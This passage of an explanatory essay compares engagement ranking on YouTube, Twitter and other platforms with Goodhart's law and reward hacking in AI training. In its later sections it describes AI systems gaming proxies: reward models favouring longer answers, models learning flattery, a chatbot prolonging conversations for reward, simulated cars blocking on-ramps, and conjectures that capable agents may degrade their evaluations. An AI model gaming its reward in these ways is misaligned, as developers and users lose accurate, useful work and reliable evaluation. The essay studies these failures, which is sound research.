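The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga has tested platforms by buying engagement since 2019. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers published 126 non-political posts from 28 accounts on seven platforms and bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers. They traced the purchases to about 30,000 fake accounts.

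| Platform | Fake engagement left after four weeks | Fake accounts removed after five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| X | 43% | 82% |
| YouTube | 56% | 55% |
| VKontakte | 70% | 96% |
| Facebook | 79% | 39% |
| TikTok | 68% or 83% | 4% |
| Instagram | 84% | 22% |
| Bluesky | 100% | 55% |

The centre's report gives different figures for TikTok in its text and its table. By either figure, YouTube removed more fake engagement than TikTok, the other platform devoted to video.

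YouTube has become much better at removing fake engagement. In the 2020 test, 97% of it was still there after four weeks. That fell to 90% in 2022, 79% in 2024 and 56% in 2025. The individual percentages are less certain than the trend, because the 2025 test used an average of only 18 posts per platform. They also combine several kinds of engagement, so the 56% is not a survival rate for bought views alone and cannot be compared with the 2018 results.

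Platforms that delete fake accounts do not always remove the engagement those accounts produced. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted 96% of the fake accounts but left most of their engagement in place. Bluesky deleted more than half of the accounts but none of their engagement.

Sellers also delivered more slowly. On average, 76.5% of an order arrived within three days, compared with about 96% in 2024. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret the slower delivery as a sign of better defences. But engagement that arrives within three days could still be soon enough to influence a list of rising videos.

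The researchers also ordered fake comments on advertisements. After three days, sellers had delivered 21% of the order on YouTube, none on TikTok and more than three times the order on Instagram. TikTok blocked all the fake comments on advertisements but left most of the fake engagement on ordinary posts, so a platform's record with one kind of fake engagement is a poor guide to its record with another.

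### Twitter's ranking and what its users wanted

Even if a platform removed every fake reaction, the real ones might not reflect what people value. Twitter was a good place to test this because users could choose between a feed ranked by predicted engagement and a chronological feed of tweets from accounts they followed. Both feeds were mostly text.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets from the engagement ranking and the ten most recent tweets from the chronological list. They mixed the tweets and asked the person about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

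Overall, people rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher than those from the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the engagement-ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a political tweet from the engagement ranking would be rated higher than one from the chronological list about 45% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Milli and colleagues also found that engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. Under the same assumption, an engagement-ranked tweet would be angrier than a chronological one about 63% of the time. Engagement-ranked tweets also contained more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations.

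Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. For political tweets, then, the ranking increased engagement but did worse on stated preference. The gap was modest and did not hold for tweets as a whole. Participants came from a site for paid online work and were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study also captured each feed at a single moment, so it could not show whether people wrote angrier tweets over time because the ranking rewarded such tweets.

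The team then ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by that person's own answers. The new list contained less anger and hostility than the engagement ranking. But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the person's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by what people say they want may therefore reinforce their political loyalties. The results might differ on a real platform, which can choose from many more tweets. The engagement ranking had already selected about half of the tweets in the study.

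Researchers who later studied the same platform, now called X, also distinguished engagement from what people say they care about. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch between the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users and the values those users said they held. They attribute the mismatch to tensions within engagement itself.

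### What platforms learned from other signals

Platforms have run much longer experiments than outsiders can, but they publish few of them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gathers results from public documents and a workshop with 18 participants from seven platforms and several research institutions. Most of the evidence comes from Facebook and other feeds that mix text, pictures and video.

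Ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. Companies can do this even better by adding scores for content quality, though the benefit may take a long time to appear.

Facebook removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were viewing about 0.4% more items than others, but after two years they were less active. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it demoted tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but ended up higher. Goodrow's 2021 account gave only the eventual gain, not the initial drop.

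According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. In a test that short, the early loss would probably have counted against demoting the tabloid videos. YouTube could therefore have reached opposite decisions about the same change, depending on how long it measured watch time.

These experiments also show why the effect of engagement ranking is hard to isolate. In the 2020 test, the chronological feed contained 70% more material from untrustworthy sources on Facebook and 20% more on Instagram. The ordinary feeds also used quality scores, and the chronological feeds lost much of the protection these scores provided, so the increase does not mean that engagement favours trustworthy sources.

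Surveys give platforms another signal. Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual items, and several had trained models to predict the answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation. YouTube's predictions of satisfaction may be more accurate. Surveys have a clear advantage over likes and comments because the platform chooses whom to ask, so a promoter cannot simply send in thousands of favourable answers.

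Participants mostly judged these signals by retention, meaning whether people kept using the platform. This is probably a better measure than clicks because people have time to become dissatisfied and leave. But people may also keep coming back out of a habit they regret. The workshop found no clear public evidence that survey-based ranking improves retention, although several platforms said privately that at least one of their survey models was associated with retention.

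### Experiments on video recommendations

Better recommendations can raise engagement by giving people videos that suit them. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes an experiment on Netflix in which an improved recommender replaced some of the most popular titles with less popular ones that suited the viewer better. People watched more, and the effect lasted throughout the experiment. This is good evidence against the idea that engagement rises only when quality falls. But Netflix chooses its own catalogue, so outsiders can't upload videos designed to attract clicks, as they can on YouTube.

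Past viewing is also an incomplete guide to what people will enjoy. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that TikTok users gave slightly higher ratings to sessions whose videos differed from what they had seen before. This suggests that a recommender can serve people somewhat worse by following their viewing histories too closely, but the association is too small to show that TikTok should ignore those histories.

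The best experiment on whether YouTube's recommender leads people to partisan videos is by Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users and selected 125, most of them from people who watched a lot of far-right content. For each history, they set up four accounts that watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. After that, the accounts behaved differently:

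- One watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched.
- One always chose the first video in the list beside the current one.
- One chose at random from that list.
- One chose at random from the homepage.

The accounts had identical histories at the start, so those histories could not have caused any later difference between them. Earlier audits only followed recommendations, so they could not show what the person would have watched otherwise.

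The three accounts that relied on recommendations watched videos that were, on average, less partisan than those watched by the account that copied the real person. The gap was small for people who mainly watched centrist channels. It grew by 0.002 to 0.003 points for each far-right video among the first 60, on a scale where the standard deviation is 0.08. Twenty more far-right videos would widen the gap by 0.04 to 0.06 points, or half to three-quarters of a standard deviation. Results were similar for people who watched mostly far-left content.

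They also tested how quickly YouTube responds when someone's viewing changes. Accounts that had copied a far-right viewer's history switched to copying a centrist's. After about 30 videos, the recommendations beside the video were indistinguishable from those for a centrist. The homepage changed more slowly, and after 90 videos it still showed a few far-right ones.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences were the main reason for what they watched, and that the recommender, if it had any effect, made their viewing more moderate. The comparison supports the second claim better than the first. YouTube had already recommended some of the videos in the real person's history, so that history reflects more than the person's own preferences. A recommender could also offer mostly moderate videos along with a few extreme ones that a partisan viewer consistently picks. Accounts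 that choose at random would then watch mostly moderate videos, even though the recommender had helped the real person find extreme ones.

The experiment took place in early 2023 and did not cover phones. By then, YouTube had been demoting borderline videos for four years and was also using satisfaction surveys. These additions could explain the moderation, so the result does not show what a recommender based only on clicks and watch time would do. It also may not apply to other video platforms. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found that TikTok's recommendations to test accounts leaned towards Republican videos, although a lean towards one party is different from a push towards extremes.

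Changing the recommendations had only limited short-term effects on people's political attitudes in the experiments described in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. People chose up to five videos from lists based on real YouTube recommendations. After each video, some were offered three that agreed with it and one that did not, while others were offered two of each. The experiments covered only one session, so they did not measure the effects of months of viewing.

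The Twitter and YouTube results are compatible because Milli and colleagues compared recommendations with what people said they wanted, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared them with what people actually watched. In an invented example, partisan videos make up 60% of what someone watches, 40% of what YouTube recommends to them and 20% of what they say they want. The recommender moderates this person's viewing, but still shows them twice the share of partisan videos they say they want.

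In that case, the recommender would serve the viewer badly but would not be the main cause of their partisan viewing. Earlier research cited by Milli and colleagues found that people often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links on other sites. A better recommender could stop treating every video people watch as one they are glad they found, but people could still reach extreme channels in those other ways.

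## What theory predicts when a proxy is optimised

The experiments on Twitter and YouTube measured particular rankings at particular times. We need to know why proxies fail to predict whether similar results should appear elsewhere. Goodhart's law describes this failure but doesn't explain it. Theorists have since classified the causes and built mathematical models of viewers, creators and AI systems.

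### Four causes of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who has a goal but can act only on a metric. For a video platform, the goal is worthwhile viewing and the metric is a ranking score. The paper distinguishes four reasons why raising the metric can stop serving the goal.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the metric equals the goal plus random error, because choosing videos with a high metric also means choosing videos with a large error. The day's most viewed video is probably good, but it probably also had some luck, such as a link from a celebrity. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact metric can avoid this effect, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest of the four to beat, by using Bayes' rule to mark down high scores. Both are right, because a platform can correct its estimate of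 how good the top video is, but marking down every score by the same proportion leaves the order unchanged, so the lucky video stays on top.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relationship between a proxy and the goal holds in the ordinary range but not at extreme values. Someone who watches a channel for 40 minutes a day probably likes it more than someone who watches for 10 minutes. If an account plays the channel for 14 hours a day, its owner may have fallen asleep or left the room.

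In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Satisfied viewers tend to watch for longer, so a platform might turn on autoplay to increase watch time. Watch time would rise, but the videos would be no better, and the platform could infer less about viewers' satisfaction from a long session.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims, such as a reply girl who copied a popular video's tags to get her own video suggested. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish parties who already had a conflicting aim from those who were given one by the regulator. They call the second kind a cobra effect, after a story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them. The reply girls' case resembles the cobra story because YouTube shared advertising revenue with them. The pranksters who sent bots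 to random videos in 2012 had no such incentive.

### A worked example of luck and gaming

Luck and gaming both give a video a higher score than it deserves, but they have very different consequences. An invented example separates them. Let a video's score be its value to viewers plus an error. The value and the error vary independently, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, half of a high score then comes from value and half from error:

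expected value = score × 1 / (1 + 1) = score / 2.

A video that scores 4 therefore has an expected value of 2, which is still much higher than average.

Another video would score 1 without promotion, and its promoter buys 3 more points. Its total score is also 4, but the bought points carry no information about its value, so its expected value is 0.5.

Even rare purchases can greatly lower the average value of the videos at the top of a ranking. With these bell curves, scores near 1 are about 43 times as common as scores near 4. If one in 43 of the videos near 1 gains three purchased points, half of the videos near 4 will have purchased points, and the average value at that score will fall from 2 to 1.25.

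### Why extra signals may not help

Combining several signals protects well against luck. If views, comments and links each equal the video's value plus an independent error of variance 1, their average has an error variance of only 1/3. At an average score of 4, the video's expected value is 4 × 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3, compared with 2 for the same score on a single signal.

The average also protects against a promoter who can buy only views, because every three points the promoter buys raise the average by only one.

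But one campaign may produce all three signals. Greenberg's method for reaching the Most Viewed list was to pay blogs to embed a video, and each embedded copy is a link. Readers who press play add views, and some of them comment. If the campaign adds three points to each signal, the average rises by three, and a video with an honest average of 1 again shows a 4, while its expected value is 0.75.

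The platform's estimate is now further from the truth than it was with one signal. It expects a value of 3 when the right figure is 0.75, an error of 2.25. With one signal, it would have expected 2 when the right figure was 0.5, an error of 1.5. The extra signals made the platform more confident without making the promoter's job harder. The number of separate efforts a promoter needs to raise the signals therefore matters more than the number of signals, since a single effort may raise a long list of them.

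Signals can also share errors without any campaign. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study the same problem in panels of AI judges. If J judges have errors of variance σ² with an average correlation of ρ, the error variance of their average score is

σ² × [1/J + ((J − 1)/J) × ρ].

Putting this into the invented example, with σ² = 1, gives the following results for an average score of 4.

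| Number of signals | Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average | Expected value of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A hundred signals with half-correlated errors are worse than three with independent errors.

A platform also cannot find a shared error by comparing the signals with one another, because disagreements between signals reveal only the errors they do not share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by substitution. If the assumed value of a video is raised by some amount and all its errors are lowered by the same amount, every score stays the same, so the platform cannot tell from the scores which account is true.

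The platform therefore needs outside evidence, such as a survey of viewers the platform selects. But it can't tell random noise in the survey from an error that all the signals share. Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside measures with unrelated errors, for instance an exact check and a separate judge.

AI developers have met the same limit. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that averaging several reward models reduced reward hacking, the AI term for gaming a reward, but did not eliminate it, because the reward models made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained against several evaluators still became less accurate on mathematics problems as its rewards rose.

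The worked example is optimistic in assuming that very large errors are as rare as very large values. Under that assumption, a higher score always indicates a better video until someone buys points. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a metric depends critically on how often very large errors occur. If they are common enough, optimising it further becomes useless or even harmful.

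A small change to the example makes optimisation harmful. If one video in a thousand gets ten extra points by accident, perhaps because a faulty web page keeps reloading it, a score of 4 still implies a value of about 2. But a video is extremely unlikely to score 10 without the accident, so a video with that score has an expected value of about 0. A platform that always picks the highest-scoring video would do worse than one that picks a video with a score of 4. But optimisation remains useful when very large values are more common than very large errors, according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025).

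### Rewards that leave something out

In the worked example, a video's value was fixed and only its score could change. In practice, people also change what they make when someone rewards them for part of it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analysed this problem for employers in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test results. Critics feared teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression, which the tests did not measure.

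Their main model assumes that a worker divides one supply of attention among tasks, so giving more to one task makes it harder to attend to the others. It also assumes that people will willingly do some work without a bonus. In their example of a building contractor, the homeowner can measure whether the job is finished on time but not whether the contractor is courteous, careful and helpful. The job is worthless if the contractor neglects these qualities entirely.

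Among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to measured performance, the best one under these assumptions has no bonus. Any bonus for punctuality would draw all of the contractor's attention to punctuality. With a fixed payment, the contractor is willing to divide the same total attention as the homeowner asks. Measuring punctuality more accurately would not solve the problem, because a contractor paid a bonus for it would still neglect the task that nobody measures.

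A creator with ten hours to make a video faces a similar choice between checking facts and designing a thumbnail. If views depend mainly on the thumbnail, ranking by views encourages the creator to spend less time checking facts. Paying creators the same amount however many people watched would be the equivalent of a fixed wage. This would work badly on a site open to everyone, because it would attract uploaders who make no effort unless they are rewarded for it.

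Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that rewarding the measured task is more attractive when work on it makes the unmeasured task easier. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking, for example, a bonus for test results does less harm and may help with both. Watch time is likewise a better target for a tutorial whose clear editing both keeps people watching and helps them learn.

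*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) applies similar reasoning to an AI system. People care about several attributes of the world, but the system's reward includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the system eventually has to reduce the omitted attributes to keep increasing the rewarded ones.

They illustrate this with a content recommender. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being, but rewards only the first two. Engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. Total utility is the sum of the four, and because attention is limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The following invented path shows what can happen.

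| Stage | Each rewarded attribute | Each omitted attribute | Reward | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Reward at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first because revenue and engagement quality start low, so increasing them is worth some loss of diversity and well-being. The system keeps optimising after utility peaks because its reward is still rising. The reward would look excellent in a test that ended before utility peaked.

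Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the eventual loss can be arbitrarily large under two main conditions. States of the world that are too extreme in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. The second condition matters in practice because some attributes can only fall so far. A recommender cannot reduce the diversity of what someone sees below a single subject, so the theorem does not imply unlimited harm from lost diversity.

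A reward can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines rewards that give some credit for a step towards a goal as well as for the goal itself. In a version with invented numbers, a chatbot earns 1,000 points for solving a user's problem and then waits 1,000 turns for the next chance, which averages about one point per turn. If it also earns 50 points for every turn in which the user keeps talking, because conversation may be a sensible step towards a solution, it scores far higher by prolonging the conversation and never solving anything.

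### Viewers' impulses and creators' tricks

A platform might hope to avoid these problems by rewarding what viewers themselves choose. But a choice may reflect impulse, as with the party guest and the chips. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, with v as the value of a wanted item and W as the value of the time it takes, the expected results of a visit are

net gain = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

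and

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

where q is the chance that the user's deliberate side wants another item and p is the chance that the impulsive side takes one anyway. Both p and q lengthen the session, but only q adds to the gain.

When v = 2 and W = 1, a session of 19 items can leave the user with a net gain of 1 (if q = 0.9 and p = 0.9) or 19 (if q = 0.947 and p = 0). The platform cannot tell from the length of the session which has happened.

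If the platform can change only p, sessions are longest just before the point where users give up on the site. With q = 0.9, this point is p = 0.909, where the average session has 20 items and the user's gain is zero. The result depends on users knowing, on average, how much they will regret. People who underestimate their future regret could keep visiting at a loss.

But content that appeals to impulse is not always worse. Suppose v increases with p as v = 2 + 0.4p, while q stays at 0.9. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, the session grows from 10 items to 11, and the gain also rises from 10 to 11. At p = 0.9, the session has 19 items, but the gain has fallen to 4.6. Engagement is therefore a useful guide to the gain at first, but becomes misleading as p rises further.

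*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models the people who make the content, whom Kleinberg and colleagues leave out. Creators choose how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks such as sensational titles. Both raise engagement, but tricks take less effort for the same increase. Viewers like quality, dislike tricks and leave if a video is worse for them than doing something else. Among the videos a viewer would accept, the platform shows the one with the highest engagement score.

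Quality and tricks can increase together, because a creator who makes a title more sensational must also improve the video to stop viewers from leaving. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for viewers who are all alike, provided that tricks take some effort or money. Their model therefore predicts polished videos with exaggerated thumbnails, and viewers cannot assume that a video without tricks is better.

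Their evidence from real content is weak. They used survey answers from 1,730 Twitter users, and measured tricks by a tweet's apparent anger and quality by its number of likes. The correlation between the two was 0.13 in the feed ranked by engagement and 0.09 in the chronological feed. Likes are also an engagement signal, so angry tweets may attract more of them without being better.

The model also predicts that making tricks harder to produce can reduce the quality of what people watch. In the simplest version, a viewer's benefit is quality minus tricks, and the engagement score is quality plus tricks. A creator therefore adds tricks until they equal quality, the most that viewers will accept. If tricks take no effort and the creator has one unit of effort available, the video has a quality of 1. If a trick takes half as much effort as the same amount of quality, the creator can produce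 only 0.67 of each.

Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms may improve quality by publishing their metrics, since creators would waste less effort working out how to game them. But in this example, the viewer's benefit is zero whether or not the metrics are published, because the tricks cancel out the quality. The argument for publishing metrics is therefore much weaker if the aim is to benefit viewers.

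In another result, when viewers are all alike, engagement ranking leaves them worse off than random recommendations, provided that a video made with no effort would still be worth watching. Random recommendations remove creators' reason to use tricks, but also most of their reason to invest in quality. In some cases where viewers differ, engagement ranking does better.

The most doubtful assumption is that viewers can judge a video before they watch it. The reply girls succeeded because viewers could not, and YouTube counted the clicks anyway. If viewers discover the tricks only after they click, a creator can use them without adding quality to compensate.

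### Two ways to compare rankings with AI training

Video ranking can resemble AI training in two ways, one of which is that creators, like an AI model, change what they produce in response to a score.

| Part | Video ranking | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | videos worth watching | accurate and useful answers |
| Proxy | ranking score | reward signal |
| People who supply the signals | viewers | annotators or users |
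| What changes in response | creators' videos | the model's answers |
| Effect of a high score | more viewers and often more money | similar answers become more likely |
| Who sets the proxy | the platform | the developer |

The models of omitted tasks fit this comparison well. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that AI developers, like people who write contracts, cannot fully translate their goals into a form they can implement. A language model that learns to write longer answers resembles a creator who pads a video. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a reward model may score longer answers higher because informative answers tend to be long, and training can then produce longer answers that are no better. This is causal Goodhart, which does not require any intention to deceive.

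A recommender is an AI model, and YouTube has trained its own on clicks and watch time. When such a model learns to choose videos that hold people's attention but that they later regret watching, it is an AI optimising a proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a recommender as their worked example for this reason.

Different evidence supports each comparison. Bought views and staged comments show how people outside the platform respond to a score, so they bear on AI only through the analogy with creators. YouTube's experience with tabloid videos and the experiment on Twitter's political tweets show what a system trained on engagement selects, so they are direct evidence about one kind of AI, the recommender. But a recommender can choose only from what people have uploaded, whereas a chatbot writes each reply and can therefore produce a form of flattery that no person has tried.

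### Outside parties and a training process without aims

Promoters deliberately game a ranking to get views for their clients. They can hire accomplices, disguise their accounts and switch to a new method when the platform blocks the old one. An ordinary training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever the reason for the high scores, but it has no aim of gaming the reward or hiding faults from the developer. This makes errors in the reward easier to fix, because the developer has no opponent trying to preserve them.

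But training is more thorough than a promoter. Many creators decline to use tricks they dislike, while training reinforces any trick that raises the score. It also tries far more possibilities. Afrin and Shihab prove an upper bound on how much a judge overrates the best-scoring of K candidate answers on average, leaving aside errors that affect all the answers equally. The bound is √(2v log K), where v measures the spread of the judge's errors. With v = 1, it is 3.0 for 90 candidates and 5.7 for 9 million, so a hundred thousand times as many attempts less than doubles it. This holds if very large errors are rare and remain rare as the search adapts to earlier scores. A trained model may break that condition by moving towards unusual answers that the judge handles badly.

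A successful trick also spreads further in AI training. A misleading thumbnail affects many videos only after other creators copy it, but a model that learns a flattering style in training may use it with millions of people. This reach, together with the thoroughness of training, makes the problem worse for AI.

It is also less certain that more capable models lack an aim. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded adversarial Goodhart because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. That judgement covered models from 2022 or earlier, and the paper warned that it might not last. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will move from exploiting an evaluation to degrading it. Their formal analysis is only partial, so the conjecture is a reason to watch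 for this change rather than a prediction of when it will occur. If it occurs, AI developers will no longer have the advantage of facing no opponent.

### Public lists and private rewards

Promoters could check their results on the Most Viewed list but not in YouTube's recommender, so secrecy gave the recommender some protection. Keeping an AI reward private does not help in the same way, because the training procedure must receive the reward. It gets a score for answer after answer, which is far more feedback than any promoter got from a public list, so the AI case is worse in this respect.

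Privacy also limits outside checks. Researchers could copy the Trending list several times a day and argue about what it favoured, but they cannot do this with a company's internal reward scores. Immorlica and colleagues expect publishing a metric to help because creators otherwise waste effort discovering how a ranking works. This benefit does not apply to training, because the training procedure already has the score.

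The developer, however, can examine the reward in a way that a platform cannot examine a creator's motives. Wang and Huang use this to adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI. They propose an index for each quality of an answer:

D = λ × (weight in the reward / true importance) + (1 − λ).

Here λ is the degree to which the reward, as opposed to the developer's real aims, drives the model's behaviour. Suppose λ is 0.5 and accuracy, pleasantness and caution each have a true importance of 1. If the reward gives accuracy a weight of 0.5, pleasantness 1.5 and caution 0, the index is 0.75 for accuracy, 1.25 for pleasantness and 0.5 for caution. The developer should expect a model that is too eager to please and neglects caution most of all.

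This puts AI developers in a better position, because they can look for likely distortions before release. Software can calculate the weights in many reward models, but the true importance of each quality has to come from experts or studies of users. The index also doesn't cover qualities that nobody listed. Wang and Huang call reward hacking inevitable, but their proof assumes that the reward omits something valuable and that the model responds to the reward. It shows that some distortion will remain under those assumptions, though it may be large or trivial.

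### Live rules and training that can stop

YouTube had to change its rankings while people were watching and creators were earning money from them. It removed many fake views only after the videos had stopped gaining real ones. An AI developer's clearest advantage is being able to save copies of a model during training, test them before anyone uses them and return to an earlier copy if a later one is worse.

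In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person who stops the system at the right moment keeps the early gains. Someone who can also change the reward may do better still by repeatedly updating it to target the attributes that matter most at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each short step brings an improvement if the system doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. If it might waste resources, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

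*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly concludes that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of detail. But some much simpler proxies can improve on the present state of affairs if people limit the agent's capabilities enough. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". It proves that such proxies exist, but the proof does not show a developer how to recognise one or where to set the limit.

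The developer needs a measure other than the reward to stop at the right time, because the reward keeps rising after performance on the true goal has begun to fall. Afrin and Shihab's result also applies here, since the same bad answers will pass a check by judges that share the reward model's errors. A developer who trains on reactions from people already using the product also loses part of the advantage, because those people experience the mistakes before the developer can correct them.

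AI systems may become harder to check as they use more tools. Wang and Huang assume that developers must check many pairs of tools as well as each tool by itself. If every pair matters, ten tools require 55 checks and a hundred require 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool would complete 91% of the required checks with ten tools, but only 10% with a hundred. The calculation is probably too pessimistic for tasks with a clear final result, because one test of that result can catch mistakes in many combinations. It is more worrying for tasks where the harm does not appear in the result, such as when an agent completes its work but exposes private information on the way.

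## What experiments on AI trained for approval or engagement found

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, training on an incomplete reward eventually worsens performance on the true goal. Researchers call this stage overoptimisation. To study it and related failures, some use a larger AI model in place of human judgement, others simulate users, and a few companies have tried engagement rewards on people using a real product.

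### How the true score rises and falls

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of human judges. This model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the team then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices.

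They optimised answers against these smaller proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the language model itself. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the large model's score rose and then fell. These curves fit the large model's score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

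reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average true score, with the starting model's score set to zero. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from those the starting model would give. α determines how fast the true score rises early on, and β determines how strongly it bends downwards later. Each method has its own α and β. The second curve doesn't apply at very small distances, where its slope becomes infinite.

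For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 (invented numbers), the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which takes about 150 answers, and falls back to zero at d = 4, which takes about 24 million. In reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1).

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the curve than a close fit to the data they had already seen.

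One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" "A sponge" scored highest of ten answers on a small proxy, with 0.23 from the proxy and 0.48 from the large model. The highest-scoring of 100 answers was about a tornado, with 0.90 from the proxy but −0.34 from the large model. The proxy's highest-scoring answer of 30,000 was about potholes, and the large model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge.

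The stand-in for human judgement also got the riddle wrong. The experiment measures the difference between a small model and a large one, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out any difference between the labels and what people really want.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times didn't help. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less from training, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. The team tried only two sizes of language model.

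The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, worked no better than stopping early. At a given distance from that model, the true score was the same with or without the penalty, though the researchers warn that other settings might give a different result. They also calculated, but did not test, the effect of collecting fresh comparisons and training a new reward model in each of k rounds. If α and β stayed the same, the final score would rise by βd log k.

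*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the curves to methods that have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the true score. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the turning point depends on M, the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy, and how far developers should let a model drift for a given M. If the turning point moves with M, a drift limit that is safe for a reward model trained on a million comparisons may be too loose for one trained on ten thousand.

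### Proxies that work until someone optimises them

Developers choose a proxy because it seems to track the goal in behaviour they have already seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking on this basis. The proxy must correlate with the true reward across the behaviour of a base policy, meaning the system before optimisation. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

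In a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars were trained to raise the average speed of all vehicles, a proxy for the true goal of short commutes. Higher average speed went with shorter commutes when the self-driving cars behaved much like human drivers. After training, they blocked the on-ramps, so the highway flowed freely while everyone on the ramps stood still. The penalty for commuting time, which measured the true goal, grew about 25-fold.

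Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and insulin dosing, in a simple game about watering tomatoes, and in a language model. For the language model, they copied the 2022 design, using a small reward model as the training signal and a large one as the true score. Optimising for the small model's score without limits lowered the true score from 16.4 to 9.2.

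They also proved how much a proxy can guarantee:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × D) / r

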